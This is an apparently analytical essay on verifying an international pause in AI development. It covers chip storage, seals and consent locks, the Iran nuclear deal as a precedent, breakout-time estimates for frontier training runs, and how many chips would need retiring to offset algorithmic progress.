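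The United States and China are in a different position, since they already have the chips and would write the rules. Permitted use matters to them mainly because it makes the agreement cheaper than a shutdown. This is a good reason to expect that a pause is more likely if it allows inference, especially in the United States, which has most of the computing power.

But income from permitted inference could also make the pause harder to keep. Barnett warns that as people come to depend on AI, governments may face public opposition to restraint, and that AI companies will have more money to lobby against it. Companies earning well from inference would keep their engineers and data centers, and would have a strong interest in being allowed to train better models.

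Permitted use is easiest to justify for older models and specialized applications, whose economic value is large compared with the help they give to AI research. It is hardest to justify for the newest general-purpose models, but owners would most want to keep using those, so excluding them would weaken the incentive to join.

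## Switching chips off without destroying them

Some chips would have no legal use during a pause, either because the rules forbid their work or because inspectors cannot tell what they are doing. The MIRI draft would keep the second group powered off under inspection. This would let owners keep an asset that may be useful again, but it would also leave the chips intact for a government that breaks the agreement.

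Governments could slow a restart by sealing the racks, removing parts or sending the chips abroad. Engineers could also add locks that open only with another country's permission. The times in this table are rough estimates, since nobody has tried these measures on a large AI data center. The estimates cover only getting the chips running again, not training a model.

| Measure | Who can reverse it | Time to reverse | When others would notice |
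|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, with inspectors present | The host government | Hours to days | At once |
| Sealed racks | The host government | Hours to days | Within minutes if the seals are electronic, otherwise at the next visit |
| Network parts stored elsewhere | Whoever holds the parts, or a host that can get replacements | Weeks | When someone moves the parts, but perhaps not if the host has hidden spares |
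| Chips stored in a third country | The third country, or an army that seizes them | Months | When the chips leave the warehouse |
| Lock that needs a rival's consent | All the licensing countries together, or someone who breaks the lock | Minutes with consent, unknown without it | At once with consent, possibly never if someone breaks the lock in secret |

### Power cuts and seals

A seal shows that someone has opened a door or cabinet, but it does little to stop them. The IAEA already uses seals at nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. Chips would need many more seals. If each rack held 32 H100s, sealing every rack running at the end of 2025 would take about 500,000. The real number would be lower because newer racks hold more computing power. Inspectors could seal whole rooms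 instead, but they would then have to watch the walls and floors as well as the door.

Under either measure, the host government still controls the building, the power supply and the police. It could expel the inspectors and have the first racks running the same day. The other parties would know immediately, but stopping the restart would depend on their response.

### Moving parts or chips out of reach

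Inspectors could make a restart slower by removing essential parts, such as the servers' power supplies or the fast network switches and cables (as in the slow-link arrangements described earlier). Without the network parts, each eight-chip server would still work alone, but it would need about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. But data centers use similar switches for other purposes, so a government could hoard spares before the inspectors arrived.

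Sending the chips themselves abroad is a much stronger measure. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention that a third country holding the equipment could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A shortage of spare electricity makes it hard to run the chips abroad, but storing them idle would take only guards and a dry building. A host with little spare power would also be less tempted to use them. The host would have to be a country that both the United States and China trust and that neither could easily coerce, and few countries meet both conditions.

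The draft itself requires something similar only when a country withdraws. The country must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either place its covered clusters under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice and has no comparable handover requirement. But the clause works only if a government that has decided to leave still complies with it. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions.

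### What happened to Iran's centrifuges

The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed and are connected by pipes into groups called cascades. The deal required Iran to disable some equipment more thoroughly than the rest, so the deal's collapse gives some idea of how long each method of disabling equipment lasts.

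At Fordow, an underground plant, two cascades kept spinning without uranium and two more stood idle. At Natanz, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from over 16,000 to 5,060, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. The deal's technical annex, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Annex I*, required Iran to store the surplus machines under continuous IAEA monitoring, along with pipes, valves and the inverters that drive the motors. Iran stored them in another hall of the same plant. It removed about 147 of the simple IR-1 centrifuges a day, but only six a day of the more advanced IR-2m machines, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*.

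Iran disabled some equipment more drastically. It took the rotors out of one cascade at the Natanz pilot plant and injected epoxy resin into the pipes. At the unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, it removed the calandria (the vessel at the core) and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed all these steps on January 16, 2016. It also recorded that Iran had allowed the use of electronic seals that report their status to inspectors.

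The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to reverse its side the following year. Iran brought the machines at Fordow back into use fastest. According to the IAEA's November 2019 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iran asked inspectors on November 5 to be there the next day, and by then it had connected a cylinder of uranium gas to the two spinning cascades.

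Iran took weeks to reinstall the advanced centrifuges it had put into storage, which had formed two cascades of 164 machines each. On September 8, 2019, it told the IAEA that it would reinstall the piping for two cascades of the same types and size, and inspectors saw the preparations begin that day, according to the agency's September report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). Both cascades were in place after 43 days and enriching uranium after 52. Iran therefore installed nearly eight centrifuges a day, slightly faster than it had removed its IR-2m centrifuges in 2015. By April 2021 the main Natanz plant was running 1,044 IR-2m centrifuges, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American research group critical of the deal.

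Iran never finished rebuilding the Arak reactor to a design that would make far less plutonium. It originally expected to operate the reactor in 2023 or 2024, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that full operation had slipped to 2026. The reactor was still under construction and held no nuclear material when Israel bombed it in June 2025, according to the IAEA (2025).

Machines left in place were back in use in a day and stored machines in about seven weeks, while the reactor was still not working after more than nine years. That gap is too large to dismiss, but it probably exaggerates the effect of the concrete, because Iran had never finished the original reactor and was building a replacement with foreign partners rather than trying to repair the old vessel as fast as it could.

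Critics had foreseen this problem. JINSA, an American advocacy group, argued before the deal was final that a credible rollback required permanently destroying all surplus equipment. In January 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security warned that reinstalling the stored IR-2m machines could let Iran produce enough material for a weapon in seven months, rather than the year the deal aimed for. It also pointed out that the IAEA could not check whether Iran had declared all its centrifuge parts. The critics were right about how quickly storage could be undone, but they said less about whether Iran would have signed a deal that required this destruction.

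Iran was able to restart in 2019 even though detection was fast. It announced its steps, and inspectors confirmed them within a day or so, but nobody stopped it. Monitoring broke down later. Iran ended the deal's extra inspections in February 2021, and by November 2026 it had still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA could still report that it had identified no repairs at the damaged facilities, but it could not verify the status of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran hasn’t tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Once inspectors are gone, small objects such as chips are much harder to track than buildings.

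### Why chips are harder to store safely

A chip is small enough to carry out by hand and works in any suitable server, whereas a stolen centrifuge is of little use without a cascade. If thieves took 1 percent of the chips from a warehouse of 100,000 H100s, they would have 1,000, enough to reach the draft's training limit in 12 days. Inspectors would therefore have to check serial numbers and switch on a random sample of chips to make sure that nobody had substituted dummies. A few hundred tests would be enough, as with re-running declared work.

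Storage is also expensive for the owner. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. An owner who expected them to last five years would lose about $600 million for each year the chips sat idle, plus the income from running them. Pressure to switch the chips back on would therefore start early.

Stored chips would stay dangerous for longer than chips in use. AI chips lose most of their commercial value because better ones replace them, and no better ones would arrive if production had stopped. Idle chips also avoid much of the wear that ends the life of working ones. After a ten-year pause without new production, supervised use would have worn out most of today's chips, whereas sealed storage might have preserved them. Storage is safer than use during the pause, but it could leave more working chips at the end.

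### Locks that need another country's consent

Whoever controls a storage building controls the chips in it. A lock inside the chip could give a rival some control even after the host country had expelled the inspectors. Scher and colleagues describe two versions in their notes. The first is mutual kill switches, which would let American and Chinese officials each permanently shut off the other country's clusters. The second is multi-party licences, under which new chips would need regular approval from several countries to keep working.

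A kill switch that waits for a command has an obvious weakness, because the host can cut the cable that would carry it. A licence avoids this by making the chip stop unless permission arrives. In the design with thousands of small security blocks on each chip, every block would check the licence independently, according to Ansari. Adapted to two countries, it might work like this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to both governments.
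2. Each government signs the number with its own secret key, together with the amount of computation it allows.
3. The chip checks both signatures against public keys stored permanently in its circuits.
4. It runs until it has used up the allowance, then stops and needs a new licence.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The allowance has to be small, though. An allowance of one week's computation would let 100,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. That is about an eighth of the Grok 4 run, but 60 times the draft's limit. The governments would issue no licences for chips that are supposed to stay off.

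The draft's main text is weaker than its notes. It allows only the Executive Council to deactivate chips remotely, and the United States and China could each veto a Council decision to shut down their own chips. Mutual kill switches would remove that veto.

None of this exists in today's chips. Developing the added processor and tamper-resistant enclosure described earlier, and installing them on existing chips, would take years, so a pause would have to begin with power cuts and seals. An imperfect lock could still be useful alongside them. Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as in IAEA inspections, and doesn't have to be unbreakable.

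### Is a kill switch a weapon?

The objection to kill switches is that they give a rival, or anyone who steals the rival's keys, the power to shut down a country's AI. If hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on those chips, this is a serious military weakness. Each side might be tempted to use its switch at the start of a crisis, before the other did. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors in chips sold to China, the company's security chief wrote that kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

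Design choices can reduce some of these risks but increase others. If chips need signatures from two governments, a thief with one government's key cannot start them, but a failure at either government's licensing office can stop them. Permanently stored public keys are hard to tamper with, but nobody can replace them if a secret key leaks. Longer licences for chips that run essential services would give operators more time to find a substitute, but would give cheaters the same extra time.

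The objection is strong for chips that a country uses every day. It is weak for chips that are already off, because no hospital depends on them and the worst a hostile government could do is ruin them or refuse to let them restart. Consent locks therefore make most sense for stored chips. For working chips, a temporary lockout would be easier to accept than a permanent kill switch, since the parties could undo a mistake.

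Opponents also have to consider the alternatives to a switch. The MIRI draft allows members to stop a violator with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes, and it cites the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Shutting down a data center remotely would kill far fewer people than bombing it. That may persuade governments to accept locks on stored chips, though probably not on chips their armed forces use.

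## How fast a locked-down stock could be turned to a frontier training run

A government that broke the seals on its AI chips would still need time to train a new model, and the other parties would have until then to stop it. This interval is called breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set limits on centrifuges and uranium to keep Iran's breakout time to at least a year.

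### How negotiators arrived at one year

For a nuclear program, breakout time is the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes the danger as a fait accompli, in which the country succeeds before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. Iran's breakout time was only weeks when nuclear talks began, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), though other estimates were two or three months. American negotiators had instructions to extend it to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, later wrote that a year would leave enough time "to generate an international response".

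The calculation is a division. Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU), which reflect both how much uranium it processes and how far it enriches it:

*breakout time = kilograms needed for a bomb × SWU per kilogram ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)*

A bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, and reaching that level from natural uranium takes about 170 SWU per kilogram. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which each produce about one SWU a year. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb would therefore take 28 × 170 ÷ 5,060 = 0.94 years, or about 11 months.

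Iran could make bomb material much faster if it started with partly enriched uranium. A kilogram takes only 63 SWU to make from uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, the highest level the deal allowed, and 18 SWU from uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. The deal therefore also capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent, which is too little for a bomb. Defense One points out that negotiators could loosen one limit in exchange for tightening another, for example by allowing more uranium but fewer centrifuges.

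Some outside estimates were shorter. An earlier Washington Institute analysis gave Iran about nine months with 6,500 centrifuges and natural uranium, or seven to eight months if it also had 500 kilograms of enriched gas. One critic found it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave about 14,000 stored centrifuges unused. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agreed that Iran would use them, but replied that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines takes considerable time. The official estimate partly depended on this delay, it said.

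The one-year figure covered only the facilities Iran had declared. American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, a route that the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls "sneak-out". Breakout time for AI chips likewise measures what a government could do with the registered stock and leaves out hidden clusters.

Iran's breakout time was also hard to restore once it had fallen. By 2022 it was as little as a week. State Department officials said that even if Iran returned to the deal's limits, its breakout time would still be under a year, because it had learned to run better centrifuges. A violator keeps what it learns during a violation, and this would be at least as true of AI training methods.

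### The same sum for AI chips

For AI chips, the finish line is a completed frontier training run. Four periods add up to the total:

*breakout time = taking control + restoring links and software + training + failed attempts and later tuning*

Taking control of the chips would mean expelling the inspectors and restoring power, which would take hours to days if the chips were still in their data center. If inspectors had removed the fast network parts, reconnecting the chips could take weeks. Engineers would also have to reinstall and test the training software and replace any parts that had failed while the chips were idle.

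The training period follows from the formula for the size of a run:

*training time = C ÷ (N × F × u)*

Here C is the total FLOP in the run, N is the number of chips, F is each chip's peak speed and u is the utilization. C corresponds to the separative work in the Iranian calculation, and N × F × u to the yearly output of the centrifuges. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents takes:

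*10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days*

A million H100-equivalents would take about 3 days to complete a frontier training run. All Chinese companies together owned roughly that many at the end of 2025, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 holds slightly more at a single site. Three days is optimistic, because very large clusters lose more time to communication and repairs. At 20 percent utilization, the run would take six days.

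The MIRI draft's legal limit is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, and 100,000 chips would pass it in seven hours. No foreign government could respond that quickly, so the draft's enforcement depends on stopping a violator after it passes the limit but before it trains a dangerous model.

### How large is a frontier run?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

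This figure shortens most breakout estimates, which usually use the Grok 4 run, five times larger, as their yardstick. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, and noted that it includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure describes "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more, and gave 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gave an older guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people often overestimate the computing power used to train the company's models, so the 1.3 × 10^27 guess is best treated as a high-end estimate.

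| Size of run (FLOP) | Basis | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Kaplan's ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0 | 2.4 years | 3 months | 9 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Estimate for Grok 4 | 4 years | 5 months | 15 days |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |

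The uncertainty about C matters a lot for a government with 10,000 chips but very little for one with a million, which would need only five weeks of training even if the highest guess for C is right.

All these figures are for repeating training runs that developers have already done. A government that still had the best models of 2026 would gain little by training another one like them. It would presumably want a decisively better model, and nobody knows how much computation that would take. Better algorithms would lower C during a long pause, so any breakout time that negotiators agreed on would shrink unless they kept tightening the limits.

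### What a 90 percent cut in chips would do

Removing nine tenths of a government's chips makes training take ten times as long, but the total time grows by a much smaller factor if the other steps take longer than the training. The next table assumes three days to take control, three weeks to restore links and software, and 30 days for failed attempts and tuning. These numbers are only illustrative, since no government has tried this.

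| Period | 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Restoring links and software | 21 days | 21 days | 21 days |
| Training, 10^26 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| Failed attempts and tuning | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | 57 days | 83 days | 347 days |

Cutting the stock from a million chips to 100,000 would mean destroying or exporting about $27 billion of hardware, at $30,000 per H100, and would add less than four weeks to a frontier training run. A further cut to 10,000 would remove a tenth as many chips but add nearly nine months. Small and medium-sized reductions therefore do little to delay a government that knows what it wants to train, and almost all the benefit comes once few chips are left.

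By the same calculation, a government could have no more than about 9,400 H100-equivalents within reach if its breakout time to a 10^26 FLOP training run were to match the one year in the Iran deal. For a breakout time of three years, the limit falls to about 2,800. At the end of 2025, 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

Lengthening the other periods may cost less than destroying chips. If removing the network parts delays a restart by three weeks, it adds almost as much delay as destroying 900,000 of a million chips. But this works only if the government has no hidden spare parts.

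#### Experiments

A violator that has to do research first would need more computing power than the training run alone takes. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, research on more capable models takes 66 percent of the company's computing power. If Anthropic had divided its 1.19 million H100-equivalents in this way, the research share could have completed nearly a hundred runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Anthropic released far fewer models than that, so most of the research computation in this example must go to things other than training released models. Kaplan names experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as reasons why computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

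If a new model needs ten times as much computation for experiments as for the final run, the total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which takes 32 days on a million chips and 322 days on 100,000. The same 90 percent cut in chips then adds about 290 days, compared with 26 for the final run alone.

So reducing the stock is a weak defense against a government that already has a tested recipe, but a much better one against a government that wants to go beyond the frontier. The figure of ten is an assumption, though, and a government could run some of the experiments before the breach. Many need only a handful of chips, so inspectors are unlikely to see them.

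#### Starting from a model that already exists

A partly trained model would reduce the work left for a government with chips, as partly enriched uranium did for Iran. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then improve it with reinforcement learning and other methods. They track pretraining with a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text.

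Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5, which had a lower pretraining loss, scored 137. Training after pretraining apparently accounts for much of the difference, although the two companies' models were tested under different conditions.

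This can lengthen or shorten breakout time. A violator who starts from nothing still has a lot to do after pretraining, and 30 days for tuning may be too short, given that the three Sonnet models came out over eight months. But a violator who already has a strong pretrained model can skip pretraining, which is often the stage that needs the largest cluster.

The best starting points may not be public. 机器之心 reported that in November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the same index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scored 179.4. If a pause began with such models intact, a government that seized the data centers might get a better model than any released one without training anything, and a limit on chips would not prevent this.

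### Keep the chips or scrap them?

Scher and colleagues accept a short breakout time in order to keep the chips, although scrapping the chips and the factories could lengthen it to a decade or more. They describe this choice as an attempt to balance political viability against safety, and say it may not be the best balance.

The case for scrapping chips rests on the arithmetic above. Once a government has a million chips, no realistic seal or inspection schedule gives other governments more than a few months to respond if it breaks the agreement. Treaties between rivals do collapse. The United States, for example, left the Iran deal less than three years after agreeing to it. A delay of a decade would outlast most governments and leave time for several attempts at a new agreement.

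However, most of that decade of delay depends on chip factories being out of action. Companies sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so factories working at that rate would replace 100,000 in about three days. Destroying existing chips causes a long delay only if chip production has also stopped in a way that takes years to reverse. If the factories are only idle or under supervision, the delay lasts until they can start up again.

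Another argument for keeping some chips is defensive, and it gets stronger as the total falls. If every declared chip were destroyed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would be the world's most powerful AI cluster. Its owners could complete a 10^26 run in ten months, and nobody else would have the hardware to catch up. If millions of chips remained in supervised data centers, the same site would give its owners much less of an advantage. Destroying all declared chips therefore requires better detection of hidden ones than keeping a large stock does.

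#### A target of two to three years

A proposal published online in September 2026, modeled on the Iran deal, would first set a breakout time of at least two to three years. This is the time needed to reach an AI model that could fully automate AI research or enable a biological attack. The target is long to allow for error, since an estimate of three years could turn out to be one year without disaster, while an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months.

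The proposal would trade one limit against another, as negotiators did with Iran. A pause that kept a stronger model might have to allow only half as many chips as one that kept a weaker model. The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a better training method, the authorities could order developers to delete their best permitted model and fall back to the previous one. The proposal would initially require the deletion of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

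Treating chips and models together is a clear improvement on counting chips alone, because either one can substitute for the other. But the target is hard to turn into numbers. With the delays assumed above, a two-year breakout time allows each government about 4,300 H100-equivalents if the dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP, and about 430,000 if it takes 10^28. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the two limits imply very different treaties. The Iranian calculation didn't have this problem because physicists knew how much uranium a bomb needs.

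Deleting models also has a limited effect. According to the proposal, the best openly published models are six to eight months behind the leading ones, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. Deleting the leading models would therefore erase at most six to eight months of progress at the pace of 2026. Regaining that progress with fewer chips would take longer, so deletion and chip limits reinforce each other, but only if inspectors can confirm that no copies survive, which they have no reliable way to do.

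The proposal also assumes that full automation of AI research was only one or two years away at the pace of late 2026. Companies set that pace, each using only its own share of the chips. A government that took over every chip in the United States would have had about 11.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than six times as many as OpenAI. Chip limits would have to cancel that advantage before they slowed research below the companies' pace.

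### Could others respond in time?

Detecting a breach at a declared site would be easier than responding to it. Inspectors would report their expulsion, and the other governments would know within a day. On the assumptions above, those governments would then have about two months to respond if the violator had a million chips and a tested recipe.

The responses MIRI lists escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Sanctions are unlikely to work in two months. Iran began exceeding the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in July 2019, and by March 2022 it was as little as a week from having enough material for a bomb. The large strikes on its nuclear sites came in June 2025. Other countries had far more than the year that negotiators had planned for, and they still did not agree on a response that stopped Iran's enrichment.

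Iran also did not build a bomb in those years. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) stresses that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Iran's breakout time had fallen to three to six months by June 2020, but there was no sign that its leaders had decided to make a weapon. The association argues that a single untested bomb would have been of little use to Iran and would have invited an attack.

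That reason for restraint is weaker for AI, because the owner of one successful model can copy it onto every available chip without training another. MIRI expects that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it believed it could reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Deterrence then depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence, since a leader who expects to control it has a strong reason to dash, while one who shares MIRI's view that it would kill everyone has no reason to.

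#### The threat to restart too

The other parties could also respond by restarting their own chips. That prospect might deter a violator who expected to gain a lead, but MIRI treats it as a danger, because states that doubt they can stop a forbidden project may abandon the agreement and join the race.

If the United States had ten million chips and China one million, both would need roughly eight weeks to complete a 10^26 run, because restoring the chips would take most of that time and training only a few days. America's larger stock would hardly matter for that first run, and a head start of two or three weeks would matter much more. This makes the threat unstable, because in a crisis each government would have a reason to move first. Longer restoration times would help even if they were the same for both countries, because leaders would have more time to check whether the other side had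 begun. The larger stock would be a real advantage for new research, which needs many experiments.

#### Stopping a data center by force

An AI data center with a million H100-equivalents needs about 1.3 gigawatts, and damage to its substations or power lines would stop it without destroying any chips. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they would lose only the work since the last copy and could continue somewhere else.

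Destroying chips has the same weakness as retiring them, because the chips that remain can still be used for a large training run. If a violator spread a million chips evenly over ten sites and an attacker destroyed nine of the sites, the remaining 100,000 chips could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days. To prevent this, the attacker would have to destroy almost all the chips or keep attacking.

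One published simulation of strikes on American and Chinese data centers supports this. In the simulation, strikes during the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years, and the attacker had to hit several dozen targets. The delays were limited mainly because new chips kept arriving, so strikes would probably have a longer effect in a pause that had stopped chip production. But the attacked country could nearly cancel the effect of one large attack by giving its surviving chips to its leading developer, and it could still do this during such a pause.

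The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites suggest another limit, since material produced before an attack can survive it. The Congressional Research Service could not say how far the strikes had set back enrichment. About 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent was still in the country, and inspectors had left. A trained model is much easier to save than a stock of uranium because it fits on a few storage drives.

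Military action is also far less credible against the United States and China, which hold most of the chips and have nuclear weapons. Neither could bomb dozens of sites in the other's territory without risking a war worse than most of what the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues are optimistic about enforcement against "rogue states", and that may be justified for a small country with one large data center. But between the United States and China, a breakout time of two months is mostly time for negotiation or deniable sabotage.

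### Does gathering the chips help a government that seizes them?

Gathering the chips into declared data centers would give inspectors fewer places to watch. It would also give the host government a complete list of the chips on its territory, with their locations, serial numbers and links. That list would be very useful to officials who wanted to nationalize AI development. They would not have to search thousands of private server rooms, and the chips would already be in buildings with power and cooling.

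This probably makes little difference for the United States. The clusters that would have to move have fewer than about 1,000 chips each, and the largest sites already exist. A president who wanted a million H100-equivalents could seize Colossus 2 without any treaty and find most of the rest at a few large American companies.

China has more to gain from consolidation. Its large site at Horinger holds less than a tenth of what Chinese companies own, and a 10^26 FLOP run there would take about five weeks. An agreement that required China to merge its scattered clusters into a few very large sites would help it build a concentration of computing power it did not have before. Washington might reasonably object, even though the merger would make China's chips easier to inspect.

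Smaller sites would each take longer to complete a frontier training run, but inspectors would have more of them to watch. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly ten months to complete a 10^26 FLOP run alone, but the 2025 stock would fill 1,600 such sites, and a government could still connect several by fiber-optic cable. With 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, there would be only 160 sites, but each could finish the same run in a month. Inspectors could perhaps allow the larger sites if the fast networking parts were kept in another country, since a government that seized a site would then be unable to connect its chips. Where that is impossible, several medium-sized sites seem safer than one very large one, as long as inspectors can watch them all.

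## How many chips must be retired to offset better algorithms

A fixed limit on chips gets weaker every year that training methods improve, because the same hardware can produce a better model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. Governments could offset this by retiring a share of the chips each year. The share required depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

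### The retirement rate

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* in a year, effective compute stays constant only if the number of chips shrinks by the same factor:

*chips kept = chips at the start of the year ÷ g*

*share retired = 1 − 1/g*

With *g* = 3, governments would keep a third of the chips and retire two thirds, then retire two thirds of the remainder the next year. The table starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025.

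| *g* per year | Share retired each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Time until 100,000 are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 13.3 million | 6.4 million | 28 years |
| 2 | 50% | 8 million | 500,000 | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 67% | 5.3 million | 66,000 | 4.6 years |
| 6 | 83% | 2.7 million | 2,000 | 2.8 years |
| 16 | 94% | 1 million | 15 | 1.8 years |
| 60 | 98% | 270,000 | None | 1.2 years |

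The annual shares for *g* = 3 and *g* = 6 look fairly similar, but after five years *g* = 3 leaves 32 times as many chips as *g* = 6. If a treaty fixed the rate in advance, the rate would therefore be badly wrong within a few years unless the negotiators had guessed *g* almost exactly.

The rule also only keeps the danger at its first-day level, when the whole stock could repeat the Grok 4 training run in under a day. A government that wanted a one-year breakout time would first have to cut its stock to about 9,400 H100-equivalents, as calculated earlier, and then apply the rule. At *g* = 3, the permitted stock would fall to about 3,100 after one year and 39 after five.

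### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

The usual historical figure for algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. This estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes gains from reinforcement learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

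*capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

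The estimate of *g* is very uncertain because it rests on only three values of *k*. The first two Llama families give a *g* of 4 or 5 and the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the third family less but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also calculate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 points of capability a year if training computation were held constant. The leading models gained 0.55 points a year in total, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A pause that froze the number of chips but did not restrict research might therefore slow progress by less than half.

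The highest estimate, 16× to 60× per year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less computation than any earlier model. A commenter on its LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The developers of both models are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computation, so later models could match them with much less.

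Part of the gain comes from a wasteful starting point, which is a good reason not to use 60 for the retirement rate. But a violator trying to match a wasteful model would get that gain too. If negotiators define the danger as "a model as good as Grok 3", the computation needed to reach it may fall at that rate for a year or two.

#### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods. They found that a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

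Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold improvement in algorithms between 2012 and 2023 for the smallest training runs, or at most 1.5-fold a year. Extrapolating their measurements to the larger runs of 2023 gives a 3,360-fold improvement, or 2.1-fold a year. That extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, the largest of which had only 29 million parameters. They also did not test the effect of better training data.

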